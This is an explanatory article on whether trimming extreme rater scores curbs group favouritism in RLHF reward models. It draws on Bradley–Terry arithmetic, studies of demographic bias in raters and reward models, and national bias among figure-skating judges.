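# Trimming extreme rater judgements to limit group favouritism in reward models

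## What are reward models, rater panels and trimmed means?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because people cannot grade every response that a language model produces during training. Instead, people grade a sample, and the developers fit a reward model to those grades and then train the language model to get high scores from it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. AI systems now do part of the grading, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

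Raters are the people who grade responses. Some may score a response higher because it serves, praises or resembles their own national, political, religious or professional group, a tendency called group favouritism. One proposed defence, taken from judged sports, is to have a panel of several raters judge the same item, discard the most extreme judgements and average the rest. The result is called a trimmed mean.

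### From human comparisons to a reward model

Raters mostly compare responses instead of grading them one at a time. A rater sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. Some projects also ask how much better the chosen response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for which three to five raters were to label each pair on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so a rater who thought both responses were valid still had to choose one. Lambert notes that developers often reduce such graded labels to a plain "A" or "B" before training.

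To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. In general the gap equals the log-odds of choosing A, that is, the natural logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B. To build the reward model, a developer takes an existing language model, adds a small final layer that outputs one number, and adjusts the whole so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the labelled pairs:

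loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The method is old for the field but still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model trained with this objective on top of a 72-billion-parameter language model.

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 69%. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and the next training step widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the step narrows the gap more than twice as strongly, because the slope of the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.31. These effects cancel out when 69% of the labels favour A. Given enough labels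 and a flexible enough model, the gap settles where the predicted share matches the actual share of raters who prefer A. If partisan raters raise that share from 69% to 75%, the gap settles at 1.10 instead of 0.80.

A reward score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt, because predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

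### What goes into a rater's score

It helps to have a simple model of the rater as well. Write the score that a rater gives (or would give, if asked for a number) as a sum:

score = quality of the response + the rater's leniency + favouritism, if the response has a tie to the rater's group + noise

Quality is the average score a response would get from raters with no tie to it. Leniency is a rater's habit of scoring everything high or everything low. Favouritism applies only to responses with a tie to the rater's own group, and noise is everything else that varies between judgements. In *Taste or Strategy?*, Liu and Shen (2026) use nearly the same model for figure skating, in which a judge's mark is the performance's quality plus a premium for a compatriot plus random noise. Before applying the model to individual judges, they subtract each judge's general leniency.

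The model implicitly assumes that raters with no tie to the group are right, which may not hold. A rater who gives a high score to an answer about their own country might be partisan, but they might also share its writers' taste in style or know more about the country than the rest of the panel. Liu and Shen raise the same problem for judging panels in general.

Now let the rater compare two responses. Leniency enters both scores equally and drops out of the difference:

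score of A − score of B = quality gap + favouritism towards A − favouritism towards B + difference in noise

Suppose response A has a quality of 6.0 and response B has a quality of 6.5. A generous rater adds 1.5 points to both, and a further point to A because it flatters the rater's group. Ignoring noise, A scores 8.5 and B scores 8.0, so the rater picks A, the weaker response. The rater would still pick A without the generosity, by 7.0 to 6.5, but would pick B without the favouritism, by 8.0 to 7.5. Favouritism cancels only if both responses have the same tie to the group, or neither has one.

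So pairwise comparison deals with harsh and generous raters for free, and does nothing about partisan ones. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a feel for the size of the damage. Go back to the pair with a gap of 0.8 and let one rater in five have a bias that adds 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing A. Those raters choose A 86% of the time instead of 69%, the pool as a whole chooses A 72% of the time, and the learned gap settles at 0.96. If every rater had the bias, it would settle at 1.8. (These figures are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements of any trained model.)

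When raters score responses individually instead of comparing them, their leniency does not cancel out. A lenient rater who favours no group and a strict rater who strongly favours one can give the same high score, so a rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish them.

### Dropping the extremes

A trimmed mean of n scores is the average of the n − 2g scores left after dropping the g highest and the g lowest. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, defines trimming this way, with a fixed count at each end. Other authors instead give the share to drop from each end, so a 10% trimmed mean of twenty scores drops the two highest and the two lowest.

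When g = 0, no scores are removed and the result is the ordinary mean. When g = 1, the highest and lowest scores are removed, which gives the Olympic mean. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, treat these as members of one family that ends in the median. With an odd number of scores, the heaviest possible trimming leaves only the middle one.

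Suppose a panel of five raters scores a response on a ten-point scale. Four give it 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5. The fifth thinks it deserves a 7 but gives it a 10 because the response praises the rater's own group.

| | Fifth rater gives 7 | Fifth rater gives 10 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.80 | 7.40 | 0.60 |
| Olympic mean | 6.83 | 7.00 | 0.17 |
| Median | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |

The Olympic mean drops the inflated 10, which removes most of the distortion but not all of it. On the honest panel, the 7.5 was the top score, so the rule dropped it. On the biased panel, the 10 is the top score, so the 7.5 stays in the average in place of the fifth rater's 7. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, use this mechanism to explain why a partisan judge can still gain from submitting a score that the rule is certain to drop.

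The median did not move, but this was partly luck, because the fifth rater's honest score was already in the middle. If it had been a 6, changing it to 10 would have raised the median from 6.5 to 7.

On the same panel, trimming can do slightly worse than leaving the scores alone if the bias is small. Suppose the fifth rater adds only half a point and gives 7.5, which is not an extreme score. The ordinary mean rises by 0.10, but the Olympic mean rises by 0.17, exactly as much as when the rater added three points.

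Trimming also makes the result less precise, because most of the scores it discards are honest. If the noise is normally distributed and no rater is biased, the Olympic mean of five scores is about as precise as the ordinary mean of 4.4 scores, and the median of five is about as precise as the ordinary mean of 3.5.

Statisticians describe the protection bought at this price with a number called the breakdown point. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, define it as the largest share of the data that can take arbitrary values while the error in the estimate stays bounded. For the mean it is zero, since one absurd score is enough to carry the mean anywhere. For the trimmed mean it is g/n, the share cut at each end, a result that *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) also gives. On a panel of five that makes one fifth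 for the Olympic mean and two fifths for the median. (Some works count the smallest share that suffices to break the estimate, which adds one score to each figure. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* follows that convention and so gives the mean a breakdown point of 1/n.)

A ten-point scale limits how far any rater can move the average, so breakdown in the literal sense never happens. The breakdown point is more useful as a count of the partisan raters whose scores the rule can keep out of the average. If the rater who gave 7.5 joins the fifth rater in giving a 10, the Olympic mean drops one 10 but keeps the other, and comes to 7.83, one point above its honest value. The median is still 7. If the rater who gave 7 also switches to 10, the median becomes 10.

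The breakdown point measures only the worst case, so the median's high breakdown point doesn't justify always using it. The half-point example shows that a moderate bias can shift the result of a rule without exceeding its breakdown point, and the breakdown point doesn't measure the size of that shift. Huber, who helped to develop the concept, thinks that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%.

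### Where the practice comes from

An anonymous article discussed trimmed means in 1821, and in 1907 the statistician Francis Galton complained that plain averaging "assigns voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted by Louis and colleagues). The case for trimming grew stronger after 1960, when John Tukey showed how badly small departures from textbook assumptions could upset standard statistical methods. Judged sports now trim scores routinely. Liu and Shen work through the score sheet of Mikhail Shaidorov, who won the men's figure skating at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Nine judges gave his quadruple flip five 3s and four 2s; the rules delete one 3 and one 2, and the remaining seven marks average 2.57. Trimming was also used to calculate LIBOR, formerly the main benchmark for the interest that banks charge one another. Banks submitted figures, and the calculation discarded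 the highest quarter and the lowest quarter before averaging the rest. Krumer and colleagues report that the International Organization of Securities Commissions recommended trimmed means for such benchmarks in 2013 because it expected them to weaken an individual's incentive to manipulate the result.

Trimming is appealing for preference data because it requires only the scores. A developer doesn't need to record which group each rater belongs to or predict which responses will trigger group loyalties. Trimming can't be used where a dataset has only one label per pair, but larger labelling projects already collect several judgements per item. Wang and colleagues already set outlying labels aside before averaging, though they do this to reduce noise, not to counter favouritism. However, trimming removes scores based on their rank, regardless of why the raters gave them. How well it limits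 favouritism therefore depends on whether only a few raters on any given panel are biased, and whether their bias leads them to give extreme scores.

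## Do raters favour their own group, and do reward models learn it?

Raters from different groups often score the same text differently, but this gap is not by itself evidence of favouritism. The groups may differ in what they look for in a response or in how strictly they score. If raters favour their own group, the gap grows when the text has a tie to one of the groups.

Suppose Catholic raters give responses that praise the Catholic Church an average of 7.5, while other raters give the same responses 6.5. If Catholic raters also score responses about cooking and tax law half a point higher than everyone else does, then half of the one-point gap is general leniency, and only the other half is specific to the Church. A study of favouritism therefore needs to compare raters' scores both on texts about the group and on texts about something else, but much of the evidence includes only one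 of these comparisons.

### Taste

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is one of the larger studies of how taste in AI responses varies. The researchers work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. They recruited 23,404 participants in the US and the UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chatted with two unnamed models at once, on a topic of their choice, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers used these choices to rank 28 models, both overall and within each group.

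A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

So age mattered nearly twice as much as politics, which may surprise readers worried about partisan raters. But the models had no particular tie to any rater's group, so the study can't measure favouritism. Some of the movement in rank is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate statistically and could trade places by chance. Older and younger people may also have talked about different topics.

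Other studies found little difference in taste between groups. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally prefer responses that sound less human. This preference did not vary significantly with race, gender or age in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models that records who the raters were. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), raters chose between a risky response and a version altered to be safer. They picked the safer one 66.8% of the time, and neither their location nor their language significantly affected this overall preference.

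### Strictness

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses from a chatbot without safety filters. Each person scored five responses on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters 44% more than White raters. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds and not points on the scale.)

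The ethnic gap may reflect a difference in strictness. The gap between men and women is harder to interpret because the researchers chose prompts about gender. Women may be stricter about all toxicity, or, if the offensive responses mostly insulted women, they may have been reacting to attacks on their own group. A second set of responses, unrelated to gender, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

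Raters also disagreed with members of their own group. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The values ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black raters, so a rater's group is a poor guide to how that rater will judge toxicity.

Pairwise labels would have cancelled any difference in general strictness, but these raters scored responses one at a time.

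### Favouring one's own

Hate-speech labelling, where raters decide whether a post about some group is hateful, gives more direct evidence on group loyalty. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analysed about 136,000 labels that some 8,500 raters had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The dataset describes both the raters and the people each post targets. For posts aimed at each group, the researchers compared the labels from raters inside the group with those from raters outside it.

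Insiders' and outsiders' labels differed significantly for 16 of the 29 groups. Insiders saw more hate than outsiders did for ten of those groups and less for the other six.

Most of these differences were mild. Giorgi and colleagues looked at the cases where insiders and outsiders disagreed, and measured the intensity of a bias as the share in which insiders were harsher minus the share in which they were more lenient. Most values fell between -0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, insiders are harsher in 62.5% of disagreements and more lenient in the rest. If insiders and outsiders disagree about 40% of the labels, a net 10 labels in 100 move towards "hateful". They found stronger or more frequent biases in a few groups, notably transgender people, seniors and Mormons.

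There are reasons to read even the 16 significant differences cautiously. The researchers accepted results at a significance level of 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05, though they did correct for the number of comparisons. Own-group pairings were also not especially unusual. When the researchers compared every kind of rater on every kind of target, 46% of the 1,950 pairings differed significantly, against 55% of the own-group pairings. (The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a pairing with more labels is more likely to produce a significant result.)

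General strictness may also explain some of what looks like favouritism. Older raters saw more hate than younger raters in posts about nearly every group, and religious raters also tended to see more than others did. Comparing seniors with other raters on posts about seniors therefore measures this strictness as well as any favouritism towards their own age group.

*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) used a model better suited to this problem. Models of this type estimate each rater's severity separately, so a harsh rater doesn't look partisan merely for being harsh (Sachdeva and Boudol, *Rating the Raters*, 2026). The 2022 study still found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own race.

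This is decent evidence that some raters react more strongly to attacks on their own group, but weak evidence about how much they would favour their group when choosing between two chatbot responses. A rater who notices insults to her own group will presumably prefer the politer response about it, so the direction of the effect should carry over. Its size may not, because preference raters also weigh accuracy, clarity and length, which could matter more than a mild group loyalty. Being quick to spot an insult is also different from giving extra credit for praise, a habit that researchers have measured more directly among sports judges.

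### Group bias in reward models

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions reward models reflect. Elle had seven openly available reward models score every possible answer to multiple-choice questions, then converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population of survey respondents. Elle compared these percentages with real people's answers to get an alignment score from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). One dataset had 493 opinion-survey questions, with answers from 60 groups of Americans.

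How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, with alignment to PRISM respondents as a whole ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. But if one reward model matched a group relatively well in the opinion surveys, the others tended to as well, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order of groups was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and hardly consistent for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. Instructing a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably improve its match with that group.

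The conversion to percentages is a weak point. Two answers with scores 0.2 apart become 55% and 45%, but if all of that reward model's scores were ten times as large, they would become 88% and 12%, with their order unchanged. A reward model with tightly bunched scores therefore resembles a divided public, whatever its opinions are. Comparing groups within a single reward model removes only part of the problem, since bunched scores will still match whichever group is most divided. If several of the seven reward models have bunched scores, this could account for some of the consistency across them. Three of the seven also come from the same project, OpenAssistant.

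Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, avoided this problem by counting how often a model scored one of two texts above the other. They tested 27 models, including some language models trained directly on preferences, and examined five strong reward models in detail. One of their tests, StereoSet, pairs a stereotypical continuation of a short text with an anti-stereotypical one.

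On StereoSet, Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 51% of pairs overall. This near-even average combined opposite biases, with 64% for gender stereotypes and 40% for religious ones. The larger collection showed broadly the same pattern. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse. On race, seven leaned towards the stereotypes and seven leaned against them.

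A second test used pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun. Of the reward models tested, Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, and Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM-8B was almost perfectly balanced, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes in about two thirds of pairs, the most of the five models. Small changes to the test also affected the results: adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reduced the share of pairs in which Skywork-8B favoured the male version from 73% to 61%.

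These results show that reward models treat social groups unevenly, but they are much weaker evidence that the models learn favouritism from partisan raters. A reward model can give high scores to Southerners' views on taxes without giving higher scores to responses that praise Southerners. A rater can also hold a stereotype about a group without belonging to a rival group. Many women, for example, expect nurses to be women. The unevenness may not come from the raters at all, because a reward model is built from a language model that has already learned opinions and stereotypes from its training text.

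### Raters or base model?

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates how the base model a reward model starts from influences it. The paper describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

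To check this, the researchers trained reward models on a small Gemma and a small Llama, with identical data and settings, and compared how the two ranked words about achievement and words about relationships. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed early on, then levelled off without closing about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons. In runs with varying amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many.

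This undermines any attempt to infer the raters' biases directly from a finished reward model. Consistent with this, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models that did better on a standard benchmark also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but the link disappeared among models that shared a base-model family. Something similar may affect AI systems that replace human raters. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four language models used as raters all showed a similar pattern of mismatch with particular demographic groups. They suspect the pretraining text is the cause, but didn't test this.

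Raters' labels also have an effect. The Gemma and Llama experiment changed the base model, but Ali and colleagues kept it the same and changed the raters. They trained separate copies of seven language models on labels from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, with equal numbers of labels from each side. Copies trained on liberals' labels scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' labels, and the gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' labels was about the same size. Training on women's labels gave responses about 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's.

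That experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the results, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Neither limitation seems to invalidate the comparison, since both copies of each model went through the same procedure. The more important limitation is that the groups differed in taste or strictness, and nobody measured whether they favoured their own group.

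There is also evidence that explicit reward models learn biases from imbalanced data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined a preference for superficial features such as length, lists and jargon, and traced it to imbalances in the data behind widely used reward models. Across these features, the models tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Reward models could plausibly learn group favouritism in the same way when the group tie is visible in the text. If responses that praise a country win slightly too often, praise for that country helps predict the labels.

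A convincing test of favouritism would combine these designs. It would hold the base model fixed, vary the share of labels from raters with a tie to some group, and compare the reward model's scores for responses with and without a tie to that group. It would also include control responses with no group content, to distinguish favouritism from a tendency to rate everything highly.

### From a share of labels to a model's behaviour

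Without such a test, we have to estimate the size of the effect from theory. The Bradley–Terry model makes the calculation short, but the result depends on several assumptions.

Take two responses of equal quality, one of which has a tie to some group. Suppose that 20% of raters always choose the in-group response and the other 80% split evenly. With one label per pair, the in-group response wins this share of the labels:

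0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

A reward model that fits these labels will score the in-group response higher by the log-odds of 60%:

reward gap = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

The developer then trains a language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the version it started as. The penalty equals a coefficient c times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A smaller c lets the rewards change the model more. This problem has an exact solution, which Christian and colleagues give in terms of 1/c. The trained model's probability of producing a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward / c). For two responses to the same prompt, this means:

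new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / c)

With c = 0.1, the odds of the in-group response rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 57.7. Counting only these two responses, a model that used to produce them equally often would now produce the in-group one 98% of the time. If it had produced the in-group response 1% of the time, it would now do so 37% of the time.

| Raters who always choose the in-group response | Its share of labels | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by (c = 1) | Odds multiplied by (c = 0.1) | Final share from an even start (c = 0.1) |
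|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 0.100 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.201 | 1.22 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.405 | 1.50 | 57.7 | 98% |
| 40% | 70% | 0.847 | 2.33 | 4,784 | 99.98% |

When c is 1, a model that starts out producing both responses equally often ends up producing the in-group response exactly as often as raters chose it. A smaller c exaggerates the raters' preference, so if 60% of labels favour a response, the model can end up producing it almost every time.

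The same multiplier applies to deserved advantages. If 60% of impartial raters prefer a response, its odds also rise 57.7-fold. Favouritism is therefore most dangerous when the responses are close in quality. In this example, the in-group response wins most of the labels unless more than 62.5% of the impartial raters prefer the alternative. If 80% do, the alternative wins, but its lead in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.58.

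The assumption that partisan raters always choose their own side is extreme. If the same 20% of raters instead have a bias that adds 1.0 to their log-odds, they choose the in-group response 73% of the time. That response then gets 54.6% of all labels, and the multiplier falls from 57.7 to 6.4. If another 20% of raters were opposing partisans who always chose the other response, the labels would split evenly and there would be no gap.

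The multiplier of 57.7 also assumes that the reward model recognises the group tie from the text and learns the full gap. The base model's influence may interfere with this, especially if few training pairs involve that group. The developer must also use the rewards on their original scale, because the result depends on the gap divided by c. Halving all the rewards before training would reduce the multiplier to 7.6. Finally, the formula assumes that training reaches its optimum, but a real run may stop well before then. The 57.7 is therefore best treated as a result of these assumptions, not as a forecast for any particular chatbot.

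Because the exponent magnifies small biases, reducing a bias has a magnified benefit too. Cutting the share of committed partisans from 20% to 10% lowers the multiplier from 57.7 to 7.4. With a multiplier of 7.4, a model that started with an even split would still produce the in-group response 88% of the time.

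## How much of one biased rater's influence does trimming remove?

The best evidence on this question comes from figure skating. The sport trims its scores, publishes every judge's marks, and never seats two judges from the same national federation on one panel. A skater with a compatriot on the panel is therefore the simplest case of group favouritism, in which one of several people giving graded scores has a tie to the person being scored.

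### How large the bias is

Liu and Shen gathered marks from the ten seasons since the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, stopped hiding which judge gave which mark. Their data cover 172 competitions, 23,254 performances and 620 judges, with 206,983 performance-judge pairs. For each pair, they calculated the total the skater would have received if the whole panel had given that judge's marks, then compared the totals for the same performance. A skater who happens to skate well in front of a judge from their own country can't distort the comparison, because the other judges on the panel saw the same performance.

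Judges scored skaters from their own country higher than other judges did, by an average of 1.73% of the season's best score in that event (excluding the top scorer, so that one exceptional skater doesn't set the unit). The premium was about 2.7% in ice dance and between 1.2% and 1.5% in men's and women's singles. It fell from an average of 2.43% in the first two seasons to 1.44% in the last five.

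Judges' favouritism towards skaters from their own country looks modest in points. Akabas, writing for the sports-business outlet Sportico, found that judges at the 2026 Winter Olympics gave their compatriots an extra 1.93 points on average in the short programmes and 3.34 in the long ones. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* put the average at 3.4 points for the 2016 and 2017 competitions. Totals for a single programme run from about 40 to above 220.

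Judges' premiums varied widely in Liu and Shen's data. The median was 1.65% of the scale, with a tenth of judges below 0.13% and a tenth above 3.30%, though some of that spread is estimation error. After correction for the number of tests, sixty judges had a premium significantly above zero and none had one significantly below zero.

Some of this premium could come from shared taste, or from familiarity with skaters whom the judge has watched for years. Liu and Shen tested this using competitions where a random draw sets the starting order. The premium was 1.99% for the first skater and 1.29% for the last. A judge's taste shouldn't depend on a draw, so taste and familiarity can explain a premium of at most 1.29%, which leaves at least a fifth of the average premium unexplained. They think judges strategically give compatriots a larger boost early on, when they don't yet know how much the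 skater will need. The motive makes no difference to trimming, which depends on the size of the premium compared with the ordinary disagreement between judges.

### One partisan on a panel of nine

Liu and Shen calculate this influence for a panel of nine judges scored with the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other seven. They assume that the noise in each judge's score is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that one judge also adds a premium a.

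To simplify the formulas, set quality to zero and measure everything in units of σ. Call the partisan judge's noise u, the highest of the other eight scores M, and the lowest of them m. The nine scores add up to a on average, so the expected trimmed mean is:

E[T(a)] = (a − E[max(a + u, M)] − E[min(a + u, m)]) / 7

In the plain mean, the premium would raise the result by a/9. The average pass-through compares the two:

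average pass-through = E[T(a)] / (a/9)

There is also a marginal version, which gives the effect of adding slightly more to an existing premium:

marginal pass-through = (9/7) × (1 − P(partisan's score is highest) − P(partisan's score is lowest))

In the marginal formula, the bracket is the chance that the rule keeps the partisan's score, since extra bias moves the trimmed mean only when the score is kept. The factor of 9/7 appears because a kept score counts for a seventh of the result instead of a ninth. With no premium, the partisan's score has a one-in-nine chance of being highest and the same chance of being lowest, so the bracket is 7/9 and the pass-through is exactly 1. Trimming therefore does nothing about a very small bias, because the chance that the rule drops the score is offset by the extra weight the score gets when it is kept.

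The table gives values that follow from these formulas.

| Premium (in σ) | Chance that the partisan's score is highest | Rise in plain mean (in σ) | Rise in trimmed mean (in σ) | Average pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.056 | 0.055 | 98% |
| 1 | 36% | 0.111 | 0.103 | 93% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.222 | 0.170 | 76% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.333 | 0.196 | 59% |
| 5 | over 99% | 0.556 | 0.203 | 37% |
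| 10 | 100% | 1.111 | 0.203 | 18% |

Real judges fall near the top of this table. Liu and Shen put their estimates into the model and got a pass-through of about 97% for the median judge's premium and 87.5% for a premium at the 95th percentile. By their formula, these premiums are about 0.6σ and 1.4σ. Even at 1.4σ, the partisan gives the highest score on slightly less than half of panels. At 0.6σ, the partisan does so on only about a quarter, because at least one of the eight honest judges usually gives a score higher than the partisan's inflated one.

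The 97% is relative to the plain mean, which has already divided the judge's premium by nine. It doesn't mean that 97% of the premium ends up in the skater's score. If σ is 3 points and the judge adds 1.9, the plain mean rises by 0.21 points, and the trimmed mean rises by about 0.006 points less. Averaging in eight other judges removed 89% of the bias, and trimming removed another 3% of what was left.

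Other estimates fall in the same part of the table, with a bias smaller than the noise in judges' marks. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites an earlier finding that skating judges placed compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did, which would give a pass-through above 98% on a panel of nine. In ski jumping, Science Norway reports a national bias of 0.22 points for one country, while marks for the same jump typically vary by 0.3 points.

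A modest premium can still decide a placing. BuzzFeed News describes a men's competition in October 2016 in which a Russian judge scored a Russian skater higher than all but one colleague did. The skater finished fourth by 0.20 points. Replacing that judge's marks with the average of the others would have put him fifth. (This can't show that the marks were unfair, only that they counted.)

Outlier filtering in general has the same problem. BuzzFeed News rebuilt the ISU's system for flagging marks far from the panel's average and found that it would have flagged barely 1% of the marks for technical elements. In *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, Dumoulin and Mercier found that the two judges the ISU suspended over the 2018 Olympics were clearly biased, but were neither the only biased judges nor the worst.

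### What happens at the other end

As the premium grows, the rise in the trimmed mean levels off at about 0.20σ instead of returning to zero, even though by then the rule drops the partisan's score every time.

To see why, suppose the premium is enormous. The rule deletes the partisan's score from the top, which leaves eight honest scores. It then deletes the lowest of these. The eight honest scores add up to zero on average, and the lowest of eight is on average 1.424σ below the true quality, so the seven that remain add up to +1.424σ. Divide by seven:

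1.424σ / 7 = 0.203σ

On an honest panel, trimming removes one high score and one low score, and the two deletions balance. Here the inflated score is removed in place of an honest high one, so the only honest score removed is a low one. In the same way, the inflated 10 on the panel of five kept the 7.5 in the average.

A real score sheet shows both halves of the pattern. According to the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), the nine judges of the Olympic free dance gave the winning couple's first element these marks:

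3, 2, 3, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4

The rule drops the 0 and one of the 4s, and the remaining scores average 2.71. If the first judge had given a 4 instead of a 3, this average would have risen by a seventh of a mark, to 2.86, while the plain mean would have risen by only a ninth. A 5 from the same judge would also have produced 2.86, because the rule would have dropped the 5 and kept both 4s. Similarly, the fourth judge's 0 lowered the trimmed average exactly as much as a 2 would have.

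The trimmed mean limits large distortions but barely reduces ordinary ones. A judge who scored 10σ too high would move the plain mean by more than a full σ, and trimming removes over 80% of that shift. It protects well against a bribed judge, a rater who always gives full marks, or a typing error. It does little against a rater who slightly favours their own side, and most of the judges in Liu and Shen's data who favour compatriots seem to be of that kind. Even among the seven cases of suspected national bias that they plot from ISU investigations, trimming removes a substantial share of the distortion only at the extreme.

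### When a second rater joins in

The cap depends on there being a free place among the deleted scores. Suppose two judges on the panel of nine share the premium and the rule still drops only one score at each end. It can delete one of the inflated scores, but the other stays. For a large premium, the trimmed mean then rises by approximately:

a/7 + 0.11σ

The first part is the surviving premium, which counts for a seventh of the result. The second part comes from noise, because the rule deletes the higher of the two inflated scores and the lowest honest one, and the effects of these two deletions don't quite cancel.

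| Premium of each partisan (in σ) | Rise with one partisan (in σ) | Rise with two partisans (in σ) | Pass-through with two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.54 | 69% |

With one partisan on the panel of nine, the rise stops at 0.20σ. With two, the rise has no limit because they exceed the rule's breakdown point of one ninth, and the pass-through falls towards 64% but not below it. The two-partisan figures extend Liu and Shen's model, which has only one partisan.

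Dropping two scores at each end would restore the cap, at about 0.42σ for two partisans. But it would also discard four of the nine scores on every panel, including panels with no biased raters, and a third partisan would remove the cap again.

The ISU allows only one judge per federation, which prevents two compatriots from serving on the same panel. Rater pools usually have no such rule. If 20% of a large pool belongs to one group and panels are drawn at random, 26% of five-person panels will include at least two members of that group, as will 56% of nine-person panels. Each member has less influence on a larger panel, but larger panels are also more likely to contain more biased raters than a fixed trimming rule can remove.

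Skating does have milder cases of several judges leaning the same way. Liu and Shen found that judges mark down close rivals of their own compatriots. In the second half of a competition, where the starting order shows who the rivals are, this penalty averaged 0.20% of the scale per judge, about an eighth of the compatriot premium. But a skater can face three or four such judges, whose penalties together come to between 36% and 48% of the premium. Each penalty is far too small to make a score stand out, so trimming leaves nearly all of the combined effect in place.

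### Redrawing the Olympic panels

Liu and Shen also asked whether biases of this size could change who wins. Their main case is the ice dance at the 2026 Winter Olympics, where a French couple beat an American couple by 0.46 points in the rhythm dance and 0.97 in the free dance. In the free dance, the French judge put the French couple 7.71 points ahead, while five of the other eight judges preferred the Americans. Under the model, 86% to 96% of the bias in the French judge's marks for the two couples remained after trimming.

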